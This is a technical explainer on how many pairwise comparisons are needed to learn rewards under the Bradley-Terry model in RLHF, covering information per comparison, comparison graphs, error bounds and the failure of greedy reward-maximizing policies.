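# How many pairwise comparisons it takes to learn human preferences under the Bradley-Terry model

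## What one comparison reveals about hidden rewards

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every option a hidden numerical score, and the chance that one option beats another depends on the difference between their scores. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. Statisticians have used it for sports results and consumer surveys. It is now also the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers infer a reward from people's choices between answers and then train a language model to produce answers with higher reward. These choices are slow and expensive to collect, especially when only an expert can judge the answers. The number needed depends on which pairs people see, how nearly tied those pairs are, and whether the pairs together cover all the ways in which options can differ in reward.

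Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, use as their running example a typical choice from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Somebody asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. The learner records this preference as a single bit, with no measure of how much better the answer was and no reason for the choice.

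### The model and what it leaves undetermined

Write r(a) for the hidden reward of option a. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The difference r(a) − r(b) is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means the better option wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 5 means it wins 99.3% of the time. The gap equals the log-odds of winning, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing.

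Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the gaps between rewards, so it doesn't change the probabilities either. Comparisons therefore can't determine the overall level of the rewards, however many are collected, and analysts set it by convention. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, require the scores to sum to zero, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) does the same. Nothing of practical value is lost, because the level doesn't affect which answer is best.

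The Bradley-Terry model can be tested against data. Log-odds are gaps between scores under the model, so the log-odds of a against b, of b against c and of c against a must sum to zero. Xing (2026) tested this in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between the answers of two language models. Cycles that no set of scores can reproduce made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, where sampling noise alone would give about 2.5%. The departure from the model is statistically clear but small, with the best Bradley-Terry fit losing 0.0034 bits per comparison. Xing points out that pooling votes over many prompts and voters can itself produce such cycles. The sample sizes below assume that the model holds.

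### Slope, curvature and information

To learn about options that nobody has compared, a learner needs some link between them. The simplest is a linear reward, r(a) = θᵀφ(a), where φ(a) is a known list of d features and θ holds the unknown weights. For a language model the features usually come from one of its last layers, which gives 4,096 of them in a model such as Mistral 7B. Let zᵢ be the difference vector of comparison i, meaning the features of one option minus those of the other, and let yᵢ be 1 if the first-named option won and 0 if it lost. The negative log-likelihood of the answers is

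ℓ(θ) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log σ(zᵢᵀθ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(zᵢᵀθ))].

The logistic curve has the convenient property that σ′(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). The derivative of log σ is therefore 1 − σ, the derivative of log(1 − σ) is −σ, and the two terms combine into

∇ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ (σ(zᵢᵀθ) − yᵢ) zᵢ.

Each comparison contributes its difference vector, scaled by how far the predicted probability was from the actual answer. Differentiating once more gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

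∇²ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ σ′(zᵢᵀθ) zᵢzᵢᵀ.

A comparison adds the same curvature to the loss whatever the answer yᵢ. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) show this in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* by writing out both outcomes and finding the two terms equal. Since every slope is positive, the loss is convex. The maximum likelihood estimate (the θ that makes the observed answers most probable) comes from an ordinary logistic regression on the difference vectors.

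The slope σ′ thus measures three things. It is the steepness of the preference curve, so when the gap u grows by a small amount δ, the probability of winning rises by about σ′δ. It is also the curvature that one comparison adds to the loss. Finally, it is the Fisher information in one answer, the standard measure of how much information an observation gives about a parameter. Fisher information is the variance of the loss gradient. The gradient with respect to u is σ(u) − y, and a yes-or-no answer y with probability σ(u) of being yes has variance σ(1 − σ), which equals σ′. The slope reaches its maximum of 1/4 at a gap of zero.

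A lopsided pair carries little information, even though its answers are consistent. Consistency helps by lowering the variance of the answer, but the answer also responds less to a change in the gap. Both the variance and the response fall in proportion to σ′. Information depends on the square of the response divided by the variance, so it falls in proportion to σ′ too.

The slope can also be estimated from labelling data. Two people who judge the same pair independently disagree with probability 2σ(1 − σ), which is twice the slope. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 73% among the labellers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. If those labellers shared one reward and answered according to the model, the average slope over their pairs was about 0.135, a little over half the maximum. Differences in taste would also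 lower agreement, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that ordinary pairs of model answers are mostly far from one-sided.

### How many comparisons one gap takes

Suppose that people compare the same two options n times, and the learner estimates the gap u between them as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of wins. This fraction has variance σ′/n. Dividing an error in p by the slope σ′ converts it into an error in the gap, so the estimated gap has variance σ′/(nσ′²) = 1/(nσ′) and a standard error of about 1/√(nσ′). A standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 100/σ′ comparisons. This is the one-dimensional case of a general result that, with enough data, the maximum likelihood estimate is roughly normal around the truth, with covariance equal to the inverse of the information. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses the general result to choose pairs for labelling.

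| Reward gap | Chance of winning | Slope σ′ | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | about 510 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | about 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 2.2 million |

The steep rise occurs because upsets, in which the worse option wins, become rarer as the gap grows. At a gap of 5, an upset happens about once in 150 comparisons, so 15,000 comparisons produce about 100 upsets. The learner estimates the gap almost entirely from that count. After only 100 comparisons, there is an even chance that no upset has occurred. In that case, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated gap goes to infinity, so no finite estimate maximizes it. Theorists therefore assume a known limit on the rewards. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is unbounded without one.

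A comparison is saturated when the gap between the two rewards is very large. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a learner's current estimate of such a gap may be badly wrong and still predict almost the same answers as the true gap. For example, gaps of 5 and 8 imply winning chances of 99.3% and 99.97%, and few datasets would be enough to distinguish them. When the gap u is large, the slope of the winning-probability curve is close to e^(−|u|), so each extra unit of gap cuts the information from a comparison by a factor of nearly three. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about the ability of either.

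When the gap is large, it is still easy to tell which option is better. At a gap of 5, a single comparison picks the better option 99.3% of the time, whereas a result by Xing implies that telling a gap of 0.1 from a gap of −0.1 with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 325 comparisons. The size of a large gap matters when the learner uses it to estimate other gaps. In a linear model, the weights that produce the gap between two very unequal answers also affect the gap between two good ones, where an error can reverse the ranking.

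Labellers may also split evenly because they overlooked a difference between two answers, which is plausible when a fluent answer contains subtle errors. Choice data alone cannot distinguish this from a true tie. Xing models people who notice only part of the difference by multiplying the reward gap by an attention factor β. The information in an answer is then β²σ(1 − σ), with σ evaluated at the reduced gap. With β = 1/2, the 400 comparisons in the first row of the table become 1,600. If β is zero, the answers are coin flips that carry no information about the reward, but a learner that assumes full attention would treat them as the most informative answers possible.

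### Many directions, and the constant κ

With more than one feature, the learner has to keep account of which directions it has measured. Two matrices do this:

V = Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ and H = Σᵢ σ′(zᵢᵀθ) zᵢzᵢᵀ.

The design matrix V records which differences people have judged. The information matrix H, which is the Hessian derived above, weights each difference by its slope. For any direction x, the standard error of the estimated xᵀθ is about √(xᵀH⁻¹x). Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, rely on a finite-sample version that multiplies this quantity by 2.4 and by the square root of a logarithmic term. It applies when the data cover every compared direction well enough and nobody chose the pairs based on earlier answers.

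The minimum eigenvalue of V or H is the amount of measurement in the least-measured direction, so it gives a guarantee for every direction. *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that √(xᵀV⁻¹x) is at most the length of x divided by the square root of the minimum eigenvalue of V. If that eigenvalue is zero, some direction has not been measured. When each option has its own score, adding the same amount to every score has no effect on any comparison, so the direction of that shift always has eigenvalue zero and analysts leave it out of the minimum.

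V is easier to handle than H because it does not depend on the unknown θ. Analysts relate the two with the constant κ, defined as one divided by the smallest slope over all possible reward gaps. Every slope lies between 1/κ and 1/4, so xᵀHx lies between xᵀVx/κ and xᵀVx/4 for every x. The lower limit assumes that every comparison has the smallest possible slope, which can be extremely pessimistic. If rewards range from −S to S, gaps reach 2S and κ is about e^(2S). Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, note that S = 5 puts κ above 22,000. A learner that mostly asks about close pairs works with slopes near 1/4, and much of the recent theory is about whether its guarantee must still contain κ.

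Papers use κ in two opposite senses, so its definition needs checking before formulas are compared. Here κ always means the large number, one over the smallest slope. Ben Yahmed and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and, for the related problem of logistic bandits, *Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2022) use it the same way. Verma and colleagues write κ_μ for the smallest slope itself, which would be about 0.000045 with S = 5, so a bound that grows with κ here grows with 1/κ_μ in their notation. Deb and colleagues call a lower bound on the slope c_μ, and Zhu and colleagues call it γ. Papers also take the minimum over different ranges. Ben Yahmed and colleagues take it over all pairs of options under the true reward, while the paper on logistic bandits takes it over every reward the assumptions permit, which gives a κ at least as large.

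### Four things a guarantee can control

Theorems about comparisons bound different quantities, and a good bound on one may imply little about another. Let Δ be the estimated weights minus the true ones. The weighted-norm error is √(ΔᵀVΔ). Its square is the sum of (zᵢᵀΔ)² over all comparisons made, which is the total squared error in the predicted gaps for pairs people have already judged. The Euclidean error, √(ΔᵀΔ), counts all directions equally, including any that the comparisons didn't test.

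Suppose answers differ only in accuracy and tone, and both true weights are close to zero, so every slope is about 1/4. Labellers judge 990 pairs that differ by one unit of accuracy and 10 that differ by one unit of tone. The typical error is 2/√990, or 0.06, in the weight on accuracy and 2/√10, or 0.63, in the weight on tone. The root mean square error in the predicted gap over the 1,000 judged pairs is only 0.09, while the Euclidean error in the weights is 0.64. If the labels are instead split evenly, 500 to each kind of pair, the Euclidean error drops to 0.13, but the error over the judged pairs is still 0.09. The latter is the error in the weighted norm, which doesn't change because a direction with few labels has a large error but a correspondingly small weight. Shah and colleagues prove the general version for options with separate scores: the achievable error in the weighted norm does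 not depend on which pairs form the comparison graph, whereas their bound on the Euclidean error does, through the smallest eigenvalue that remains after removing the common shift.

Users of a reward model care less about its weights than about the choices it leads to. The suboptimality gap measures how much less reward the learner's final policy earns than the best policy. Zhu and colleagues average this loss over prompts, and Verma and colleagues take the worst prompt. A large error in the weights may not increase the gap. If all candidate answers have the same tone, for example, a wrong weight on tone doesn't change which one is chosen. But an error can also cause a large loss, as Zhu and colleagues show with four options, A to D, whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. People compare A with B n − 1 times and B with C once. A and B share a bad feature that C and D lack, and only the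 comparison of B with C provides information about its weight. B wins that comparison with probability 0.27. When it does, the fitted model treats the bad feature as a good one and will typically recommend A or B, at a loss of at least 1 compared with D. The expected suboptimality gap therefore stays above 0.1 however large n becomes, even though the average squared error over the judged pairs shrinks towards zero.

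Zhao and Jun object that the suboptimality gap doesn't reflect how a reward model ranks the answers below the best one. A model that identifies the best of three answers but misorders the other two has a gap of zero, even though training may depend on their order.

Regret measures how far the options shown during learning fall short of the best one. It is the usual performance measure for dueling bandits, online problems in which the learner picks two options each round and sees only which one wins. If the best option has reward 1 and the learner shows options worth 0.9 and 0.3, the average regret of the round is 0.4, the best reward minus the mean of the two. The weak regret counts only the better option shown and is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues add the two losses instead of averaging them, which gives 0.8. For a finite set of options, Deb and colleagues measure lost winning probability instead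 of lost reward, which gives about 0.10 here and can never exceed 1/2 in a round. Under all these definitions, showing the best option against itself has zero regret, but its difference vector is also zero, so the answer adds nothing to V or H.

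## Choosing the pairs in advance: comparison graphs

The simplest way to collect comparisons is to fix the list of pairs before anyone answers. Shah and colleagues worked out how much can be learned from such a list about d items without features. Each item then has its own reward, which the learner can't guess from similar items. The learner can find out about a pair that nobody compared only through chains of other comparisons, so which pairs are on the list matters as well as how many.

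### The Laplacian of a list of pairs

Draw a point for each item and a line between two items if the list contains that pair. Give the line a weight w_jk, equal to the fraction of the n comparisons that go to items j and k. This is the comparison graph. The difference vector z of a comparison has a 1 for one item, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. The Laplacian of the graph is the design matrix divided by the number of comparisons:

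L = V/n = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ.

For any vector x with one number per item, summing over all pairs gives

xᵀLx = Σ w_jk (x_j − x_k)².

If Δ is again the error in the estimated rewards, then ΔᵀLΔ is the squared weighted norm of Δ divided by n. This equals the squared error in the estimated reward gap between the two compared items, averaged over all comparisons.

The smallest eigenvalue of L is always zero, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, shows how much information the comparisons give about the least-measured of the remaining directions. It is also zero if the items fall into two groups with no comparisons between them. Suppose labellers compare poems only with poems and proofs only with proofs. Raising every poem's reward by the same amount changes none of the gaps they judge, so no number of answers can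 place the poems relative to the proofs. The graph must therefore be connected, with a chain of compared pairs between any two items.

### Two error bounds

The minimax error is the error of the best possible estimator on the rewards where it does worst. Shah and colleagues assume that every reward lies between −B and B, and they describe the preference curve with two constants. Under the Bradley-Terry model, γ is the smallest slope over the allowed gaps, or 1/κ, and ζ is the largest slope divided by the smallest, or κ/4. Once n is large enough, the minimax value of E[ΔᵀLΔ] lies between

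c₁ · (1/ζ) · d/n and c₂ · (ζ²/γ²) · d/n,

where c₁ and c₂ are fixed numbers. The maximum likelihood estimate achieves the upper bound.

The proof of the upper bound shows why the graph doesn't appear in it. Let g be the gradient of the average loss at the true rewards, and let L† be the inverse of L on every direction except the common shift. The loss curves by at least γL, so its minimizer satisfies γΔᵀLΔ ≤ −gᵀΔ. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives ΔᵀLΔ ≤ gᵀL†g/γ². The gradient is pure noise, an average of terms (σ − yᵢ)zᵢ in which σ − yᵢ has variance σ′, which is at most 1/4. Hence

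E[gᵀL†g] ≤ (1/4n²) Σᵢ zᵢᵀL†zᵢ = (d − 1)/(4n),

and the graph has cancelled out. A direction that few comparisons measure has less noise in its gradient and less curvature, in the same proportion.

The proof of the lower bound constructs a set of reward vectors, exponentially many in d. They are well separated in the Laplacian norm, but n answers aren't enough to tell them apart reliably. How easily two reward vectors can be distinguished from the answers also depends on their distance in that norm, so the graph again cancels out of the bound.

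These bounds match only if κ counts as a constant. With B = 1, κ is 9.5, which makes 1/ζ about 0.42 and ζ²/γ² about 510. (The journal version by Shah and colleagues prints γ = 0.25 and ζ = 1.43 for this case, but its definitions give 0.105 and 2.38.) Much of the difference between 0.42 and 510 arises because the theorem covers a family of preference curves. The calculation above uses the exact variance of a Bradley-Terry answer and gives κ²(d − 1)/(4n), where κ²/4 is about 23.

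The Euclidean error does depend on the graph. Both the estimated and the true rewards sum to zero, so Δ has no component along the common shift and ΔᵀLΔ is at least λ₂ΔᵀΔ. Dividing by λ₂ gives

E[ΔᵀΔ] ≤ c₂ · (ζ²/γ²) · d/(λ₂n).

Every difference vector has squared length 2, so the eigenvalues of L sum to 2 for any list of pairs. One eigenvalue is zero and the other d − 1 average 2/(d − 1), so λ₂, the smallest of these, can't exceed that average. The smallest total error possible with any list is therefore of order d²/n, which a matching lower bound confirms. At that rate, doubling the number of items doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same average error per item.

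### Ten items on three graphs

Suppose there are 10 items and 900 comparisons. The complete graph compares all 45 pairs 20 times each. A star compares one central item with each of the other nine, 100 times each. A path puts the items in a row and compares each with the next, 100 times per pair.

| Graph | λ₂ | 1/λ₂ | 9/λ₂ | Sum of inverse non-zero eigenvalues | Typical error per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
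| Complete | 0.222 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 0.13 |
| Star | 0.111 | 9 | 81 | 72.9 | 0.18 |
| Path | 0.0109 | 91.9 | 827 | 148.5 | 0.26 |

The last column assumes nearly equal rewards, so that every slope is about 1/4. The covariance of the estimate is then about 4L†/n, and the total squared error is 4/n times the sum of inverse eigenvalues. A bound based on λ₂ treats all nine directions as if they were as badly measured as the worst one. This is exact for the complete graph, where all nine are measured equally well, but it overstates the path's total error more than fivefold. The path's worst-measured direction is a gradual rise in reward from one end of the row to the other, which changes each compared gap only slightly. That direction accounts for 62% of the path's total error. The λ₂ bound is about 20 times as large for the path as for the complete graph, but the total squared error is only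 3.7 times as large.

On the path, the gap between neighbouring items has a standard error of 0.2. The gap between the two ends is the sum of nine such gaps with independent errors, so its standard error is 0.6. On the star, any two outer items are two steps apart, so their gap has a standard error of 0.28. On the complete graph, the standard error is 0.2 for every pair. A pair's twenty direct comparisons alone would give 0.45, but indirect comparisons through the other eight items supply the rest of the information.

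Electrical resistance also adds up along a chain and falls when there are parallel routes. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, made the analogy exact by treating each compared pair as a unit resistor. Their estimator converts each pair's win rate into log-odds and fits the rewards by least squares. When people compare each pair k times and k is large, its squared relative error in the exponentiated rewards is at most of order b²Ω/k, where Ω is the largest resistance between any two items and b is e raised to the largest reward gap. No method can achieve an error lower than the average resistance divided by k, up to a constant factor. The average resistance is proportional to the sum of the graph's inverse eigenvalues, so this sum describes total error better than λ₂ does.

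Shah and colleagues had proved that the total error scales as the sum of the inverse eigenvalues divided by n when people give noisy numerical differences, and they conjectured the same for comparisons. Lee and Courtade's *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* confirmed one direction of the conjecture with stronger lower bounds. *Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model* (2020) determined the rate up to a constant factor for the Bradley-Terry model when each pair is compared many times.

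The differences widen as the number of items grows. The sum is about d²/2 for the complete graph, d² for the star and d³/6 for the path. A graph can include many pairs and still have a large sum. Two complete groups of five items joined by a single pair make 21 distinct pairs, more than twice as many as the star, but the sum is 103 because only one pair links the groups. The complete graph needs at least one comparison for each of its d(d − 1)/2 pairs, which is 499,500 for 1,000 items. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend expanders when few comparisons are available. In an expander, each item appears in only a few pairs but no group of items is poorly linked to the rest. Expanders achieve the same d²/n rate.

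The results of an experiment with people broadly matched this ordering. Shah and colleagues recruited 140 workers for each of three tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The workers compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs or the distances between cities, using one of five graphs assigned at random. The complete graph gave the lowest error and the path the highest.

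However, the Laplacian doesn't include the slopes, which can undo the advantage of a good graph. If the central item of a star is 5 units better than all the others, it wins almost every comparison, so the slopes are small. The star then needs about 38 times as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy as it would if all the items were equally good. Someone who chooses the pairs in advance can't rule this out without some idea of the rewards.

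### Unbounded rewards and numeric scores

Without the limit B, the worst-case expected error is infinite for every n. Whatever the true rewards, there is a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ that the better item wins all n comparisons, and any finite estimate based on those answers can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

Choice probabilities can still be learned without a bound on the score gaps, because huge gaps all imply nearly the same probability, but the list of pairs must be much longer. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that must predict people's choices from every subset of the items to a fixed accuracy. If the pairs are fixed in advance, the learner needs at least order d² log d comparisons. The proof uses items divided into groups of two, with each group far better than the one before. Only a comparison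 within a group has an uncertain answer, and the learner doesn't know the groups when it fixes the list, so the list must cover nearly all pairs. A learner that chooses pairs as answers arrive needs only order d log d comparisons.

Asking for numeric scores instead of comparisons doesn't improve the rate. If n/d people score each item and each score has standard deviation s, the total squared error is s²d²/n. For nearly equal items, comparisons on the complete graph give about 2d²/n, so scores are better when s is below about 1.4 reward units, regardless of n and d. Asking people to pick the best of a small number of items also changes only the constants.

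In practice, scoring is often noisier than comparing. Shah and colleagues randomly assigned 100 workers in each of seven tasks either to score items or to compare them, and then turned the scores into comparisons. Direct comparisons had lower error in six tasks. For the areas of circles, the error was 6% for direct comparisons and 17% for those derived from scores. The exception was rating advertising slogans, which had no correct answer, so the study measured error by how much workers disagreed. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks.

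### When preferences do not follow the model

All these error bounds assume that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, or another known curve, for some set of rewards. Real preferences may not. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what the fit approaches in that case. Let p_jk be the true probability that item j beats item k. With unlimited data, the average loss of a set of rewards is

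constant + Σ w_jk · KL(p_jk ‖ σ(r_j − r_k)),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability predicts outcomes that follow another. The fit approaches the Bradley-Terry model that is closest to the true probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it.

When preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the comparison graph affects the fitted rewards as well as their accuracy. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 70% of the time. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If the list omits the pair of a and c, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly and adds their reward gaps, which gives a an 84% chance of beating c. The true figure is 30%, and more data on the same two pairs won't correct the error.

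A star or a path can't reveal a departure from the Bradley-Terry model, because it contains no cycles. With 10 items, either graph yields nine log-odds, which the model can always match exactly by adjusting nine differences in reward. The complete graph yields 45 log-odds, but the model still has only nine differences to adjust, which leaves 36 independent checks on the model. This is a reason to include some redundant pairs even when a star would estimate the rewards accurately enough.

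Pukdee and colleagues also show that a dataset fits the Bradley-Terry model if, for each prompt, the winning answer is drawn from one distribution, p₊, and the losing answer independently from another, p₋. The odds that answer y beats y′ are then p₊(y)p₋(y′) divided by p₊(y′)p₋(y). These odds split into a factor for each answer, so the model holds with reward log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). Conversely, any preferences that follow the model match those of some dataset built this way. The answers are not independent if, say, someone writes each winning answer by editing the losing one. Even when they are independent, the reward reflects how the two answer sources differ, which may not be what people value.

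One simulation used preferences altered so that the Bradley-Terry model no longer held but its closest fit stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the fitted reward fell from 0.25 to 0.07, much as it did with unaltered preferences. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 6.9 to 2.8 for unaltered preferences.

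### Connectivity without a graph

Language-model answers rarely recur across prompts, so a graph of individual answers is of little use. Pukdee and colleagues replace λ₂ with a connectivity constant, λ_conn, that applies to any class of reward functions. It is the smallest value of a ratio over all pairs of functions f and g in the class. The numerator is the mean squared difference between the gaps that f and g assign to the compared pairs, and the denominator is the variance of f − g over the test answers. If λ_conn is small, two reward functions can nearly agree on the training pairs and still disagree about the test answers. For d items with separate rewards and a uniform test distribution, λ_conn equals dλ₂, which is 2.2, 1.1 and 0.11 for the three graphs in the table. For rewards that are linear in features, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares the training pairs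 with the test answers.

Their bound on the mean squared error in test gaps is proportional to κ/λ_conn times a term for the complexity of the function class and the sampling error. The bound covers neural networks, but it shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data, compared with twice as much for the bounds for separate rewards. It also assumes that the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model for some target reward, which may lie outside the function class. For preferences that violate the model, the theory establishes what the fit converges to but not how quickly it converges.

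Pukdee and colleagues measured the constant on four public datasets. They trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each dataset, using features from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them all on answers from UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets.

| Training data | λ_conn (× 10⁻⁴) | Average reward gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
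| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity, which focus on safety, did worst on UltraFeedback's general instructions. SHP had the highest connectivity but came second, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its smaller reward gaps. Four datasets are weak evidence, and the connectivity constant is hard to estimate. By definition it equals 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, yet the estimate for UltraFeedback against its own test set was 0.0009. The constant is a minimum over thousands of directions, so the estimate probably reflects directions that a sample of 10,000 pairs happens to cover poorly, as well as real differences between datasets.

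## Fitting a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons

In RLHF each prompt has its own answers, so the learner needs features to apply what it learns from one pair to another. Zhu and colleagues analysed a linear reward with d features, where the learner fits the weights θ by maximum likelihood. They prove that the fitted reward predicts the reward gaps between compared answers well, whichever pairs people judged. However, the policy that chooses the answer with the highest fitted reward can still fail, however many comparisons there are.

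### Proof of the error bound

Suppose that every feature vector has length at most L and the true weights θ* have length at most B. Each reward then lies between −LB and LB, and each gap between −2LB and 2LB. The estimate θ̂ maximizes the likelihood among weights of length at most B. Let W = V/n + λI, where V is the design matrix, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps W invertible when the comparisons miss some direction. The error Δ = θ̂ − θ* satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

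√(ΔᵀWΔ) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²),

where C is a fixed number and γ is the smallest slope over the possible gaps. The proof adapts the argument of Shah and colleagues for separate scores to arbitrary features.

The first step is the same as for separate scores. Every slope is at least γ, so the average loss is strongly convex with constant γ in the norm weighted by V/n. Moving from θ* to θ̂ therefore raises the product of the gradient with Δ by at least γΔᵀ(V/n)Δ. At θ̂ this product can't be positive, since a small step back towards θ* would then lower the loss. If g is the gradient at θ*, it follows that

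γΔᵀ(V/n)Δ ≤ −gᵀΔ.

The gradient at the true weights is again pure noise, g = (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢzᵢ with εᵢ = σ(zᵢᵀθ*) − yᵢ. Given the list of pairs, the εᵢ are independent, have mean zero and lie between −1 and 1. This step needs a fixed dataset, because if earlier answers influence which pairs come later, the later vectors zᵢ depend on the earlier noise.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, −gᵀΔ is at most √(gᵀW⁻¹g) times √(ΔᵀWΔ). The first factor is the square root of a quadratic form in the noise, gᵀW⁻¹g = εᵀMε, with M = XW⁻¹Xᵀ/n² and the difference vectors as the rows of X. At most d eigenvalues of M are non-zero, and none exceeds 1/n, because W⁻¹ cancels the V/n that the difference vectors contribute. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors*, bound how far such a form can exceed its average. Their method multiplies the noise by an independent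 Gaussian vector, which replaces the quadratic form with a linear one that is easier to control. Each εᵢ has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1/2, so their theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gᵀW⁻¹g ≤ (d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ))/(4n).

With 4,096 features and δ = 0.05, the bracket is about 4,324, which is 6% more than d. So a bound that holds with 95% probability is only slightly larger than a bound on the average.

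It remains to combine the pieces. Write x for √(ΔᵀWΔ) and G for √(gᵀW⁻¹g). Both θ̂ and θ* have length at most B, so Δ has length at most 2B and the λ term adds at most 4λB² to x². Therefore

x² ≤ Gx/γ + 4λB², which implies x ≤ G/γ + 2B√λ.

Inserting the bound on G gives the result. If the comparisons cover every direction, λ can be zero. Otherwise, setting λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n) makes the two terms of the bound equal and loosens the bound by only a constant factor.

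### Curvature and coverage in the bound

The bound depends on curvature through γ, which scales the error equally in every direction, and on coverage through W, which determines how large the error can be in each direction. Dividing the squared weighted error by the minimum eigenvalue of W gives a bound on the squared Euclidean error. Difference vectors have length at most 2L, so the eigenvalues of V/n sum to at most 4L² and the smallest is at most 4L²/d. Even perfectly spread comparisons therefore give a bound of order d²/(γ²L²n) on the squared Euclidean error, the same growth in d as for separate scores.

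The value of γ is 1/(2 + e⁻ᵘ + eᵘ), where u is the largest possible gap. Zhu and colleagues state the bound above, their Lemma 3.1, with u = LB, but the correct limit on the gaps is 2LB. The lemma's proof uses 2LB, as does their Theorem 4.2, which covers rankings as well as pairs and should agree with the lemma for pairs.

| LB | γ with u = LB | γ with u = 2LB | 1/γ² with u = LB | 1/γ² with u = 2LB |
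|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.105 | 26 | 91 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.000045 | 22,600 | 485 million |

The bound requires a number of comparisons proportional to 1/γ². For 4,096 features and a target root mean square error of 0.1 in the compared gaps, the calculation above with u = 2LB gives 9.8 million comparisons for LB = 1 and 52 trillion for LB = 5.

The second figure is far too high because the proof combines the smallest possible curvature, γ, with the largest possible noise variance, 1/4. A pair with curvature γ also has noise variance γ. If every pair were like this, the large-sample formula for the error would give about 9 billion comparisons, and analyses that use the curvature at each actual pair can give far fewer. The number is also high partly because the bound requires accurate numerical rewards. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026)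 notes that the sample complexity of Bradley-Terry maximum likelihood grows exponentially with the largest reward. It proposes judging a reward model by its errors in pairwise win rates instead, which can be far smaller than its squared errors in reward.

Labellers often rank several answers at once, as they did for InstructGPT. OpenAI split each ranking of K answers into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted them as if they were separate comparisons. Under Theorem 4.2, this method has the same error bound, with n as the number of rankings and V/n as an average over all the pairs. The bound doesn't shrink as K grows unless the extra pairs improve coverage. Fitting the probability of the whole ranking is more accurate when data are plentiful. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations with three features, this advantage was larger for rankings of nine answers than of four.

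### How the greedy policy fails

A greedy policy picks the answer with the highest estimated reward. The earlier example with options A to D shows how this can fail. Their rewards come from two features, a bad one with weight −1 and a good one with weight 0.1. Option A has both, B has only the bad one, C has neither and D has only the good one. The comparisons of A with B measure only the good feature, so the single comparison of B with C is the only evidence about the bad one.

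When B wins that comparison, the likelihood keeps rising with the weight on the bad feature, so the fit raises this weight until θ reaches its maximum length, which is 2 in this example. The estimated weight ends up near 1.4. This adds about 1.4 to the estimated reward of any option with the bad feature, which lifts A above D and B above C, and the greedy policy then loses at least 1. Since B wins with probability 0.27, the expected loss approaches 0.27 as n grows, which is above the 0.1 in the theorem. The published argument assumes n > 500, but smaller datasets don't help, because they contain the same single comparison of B with C.

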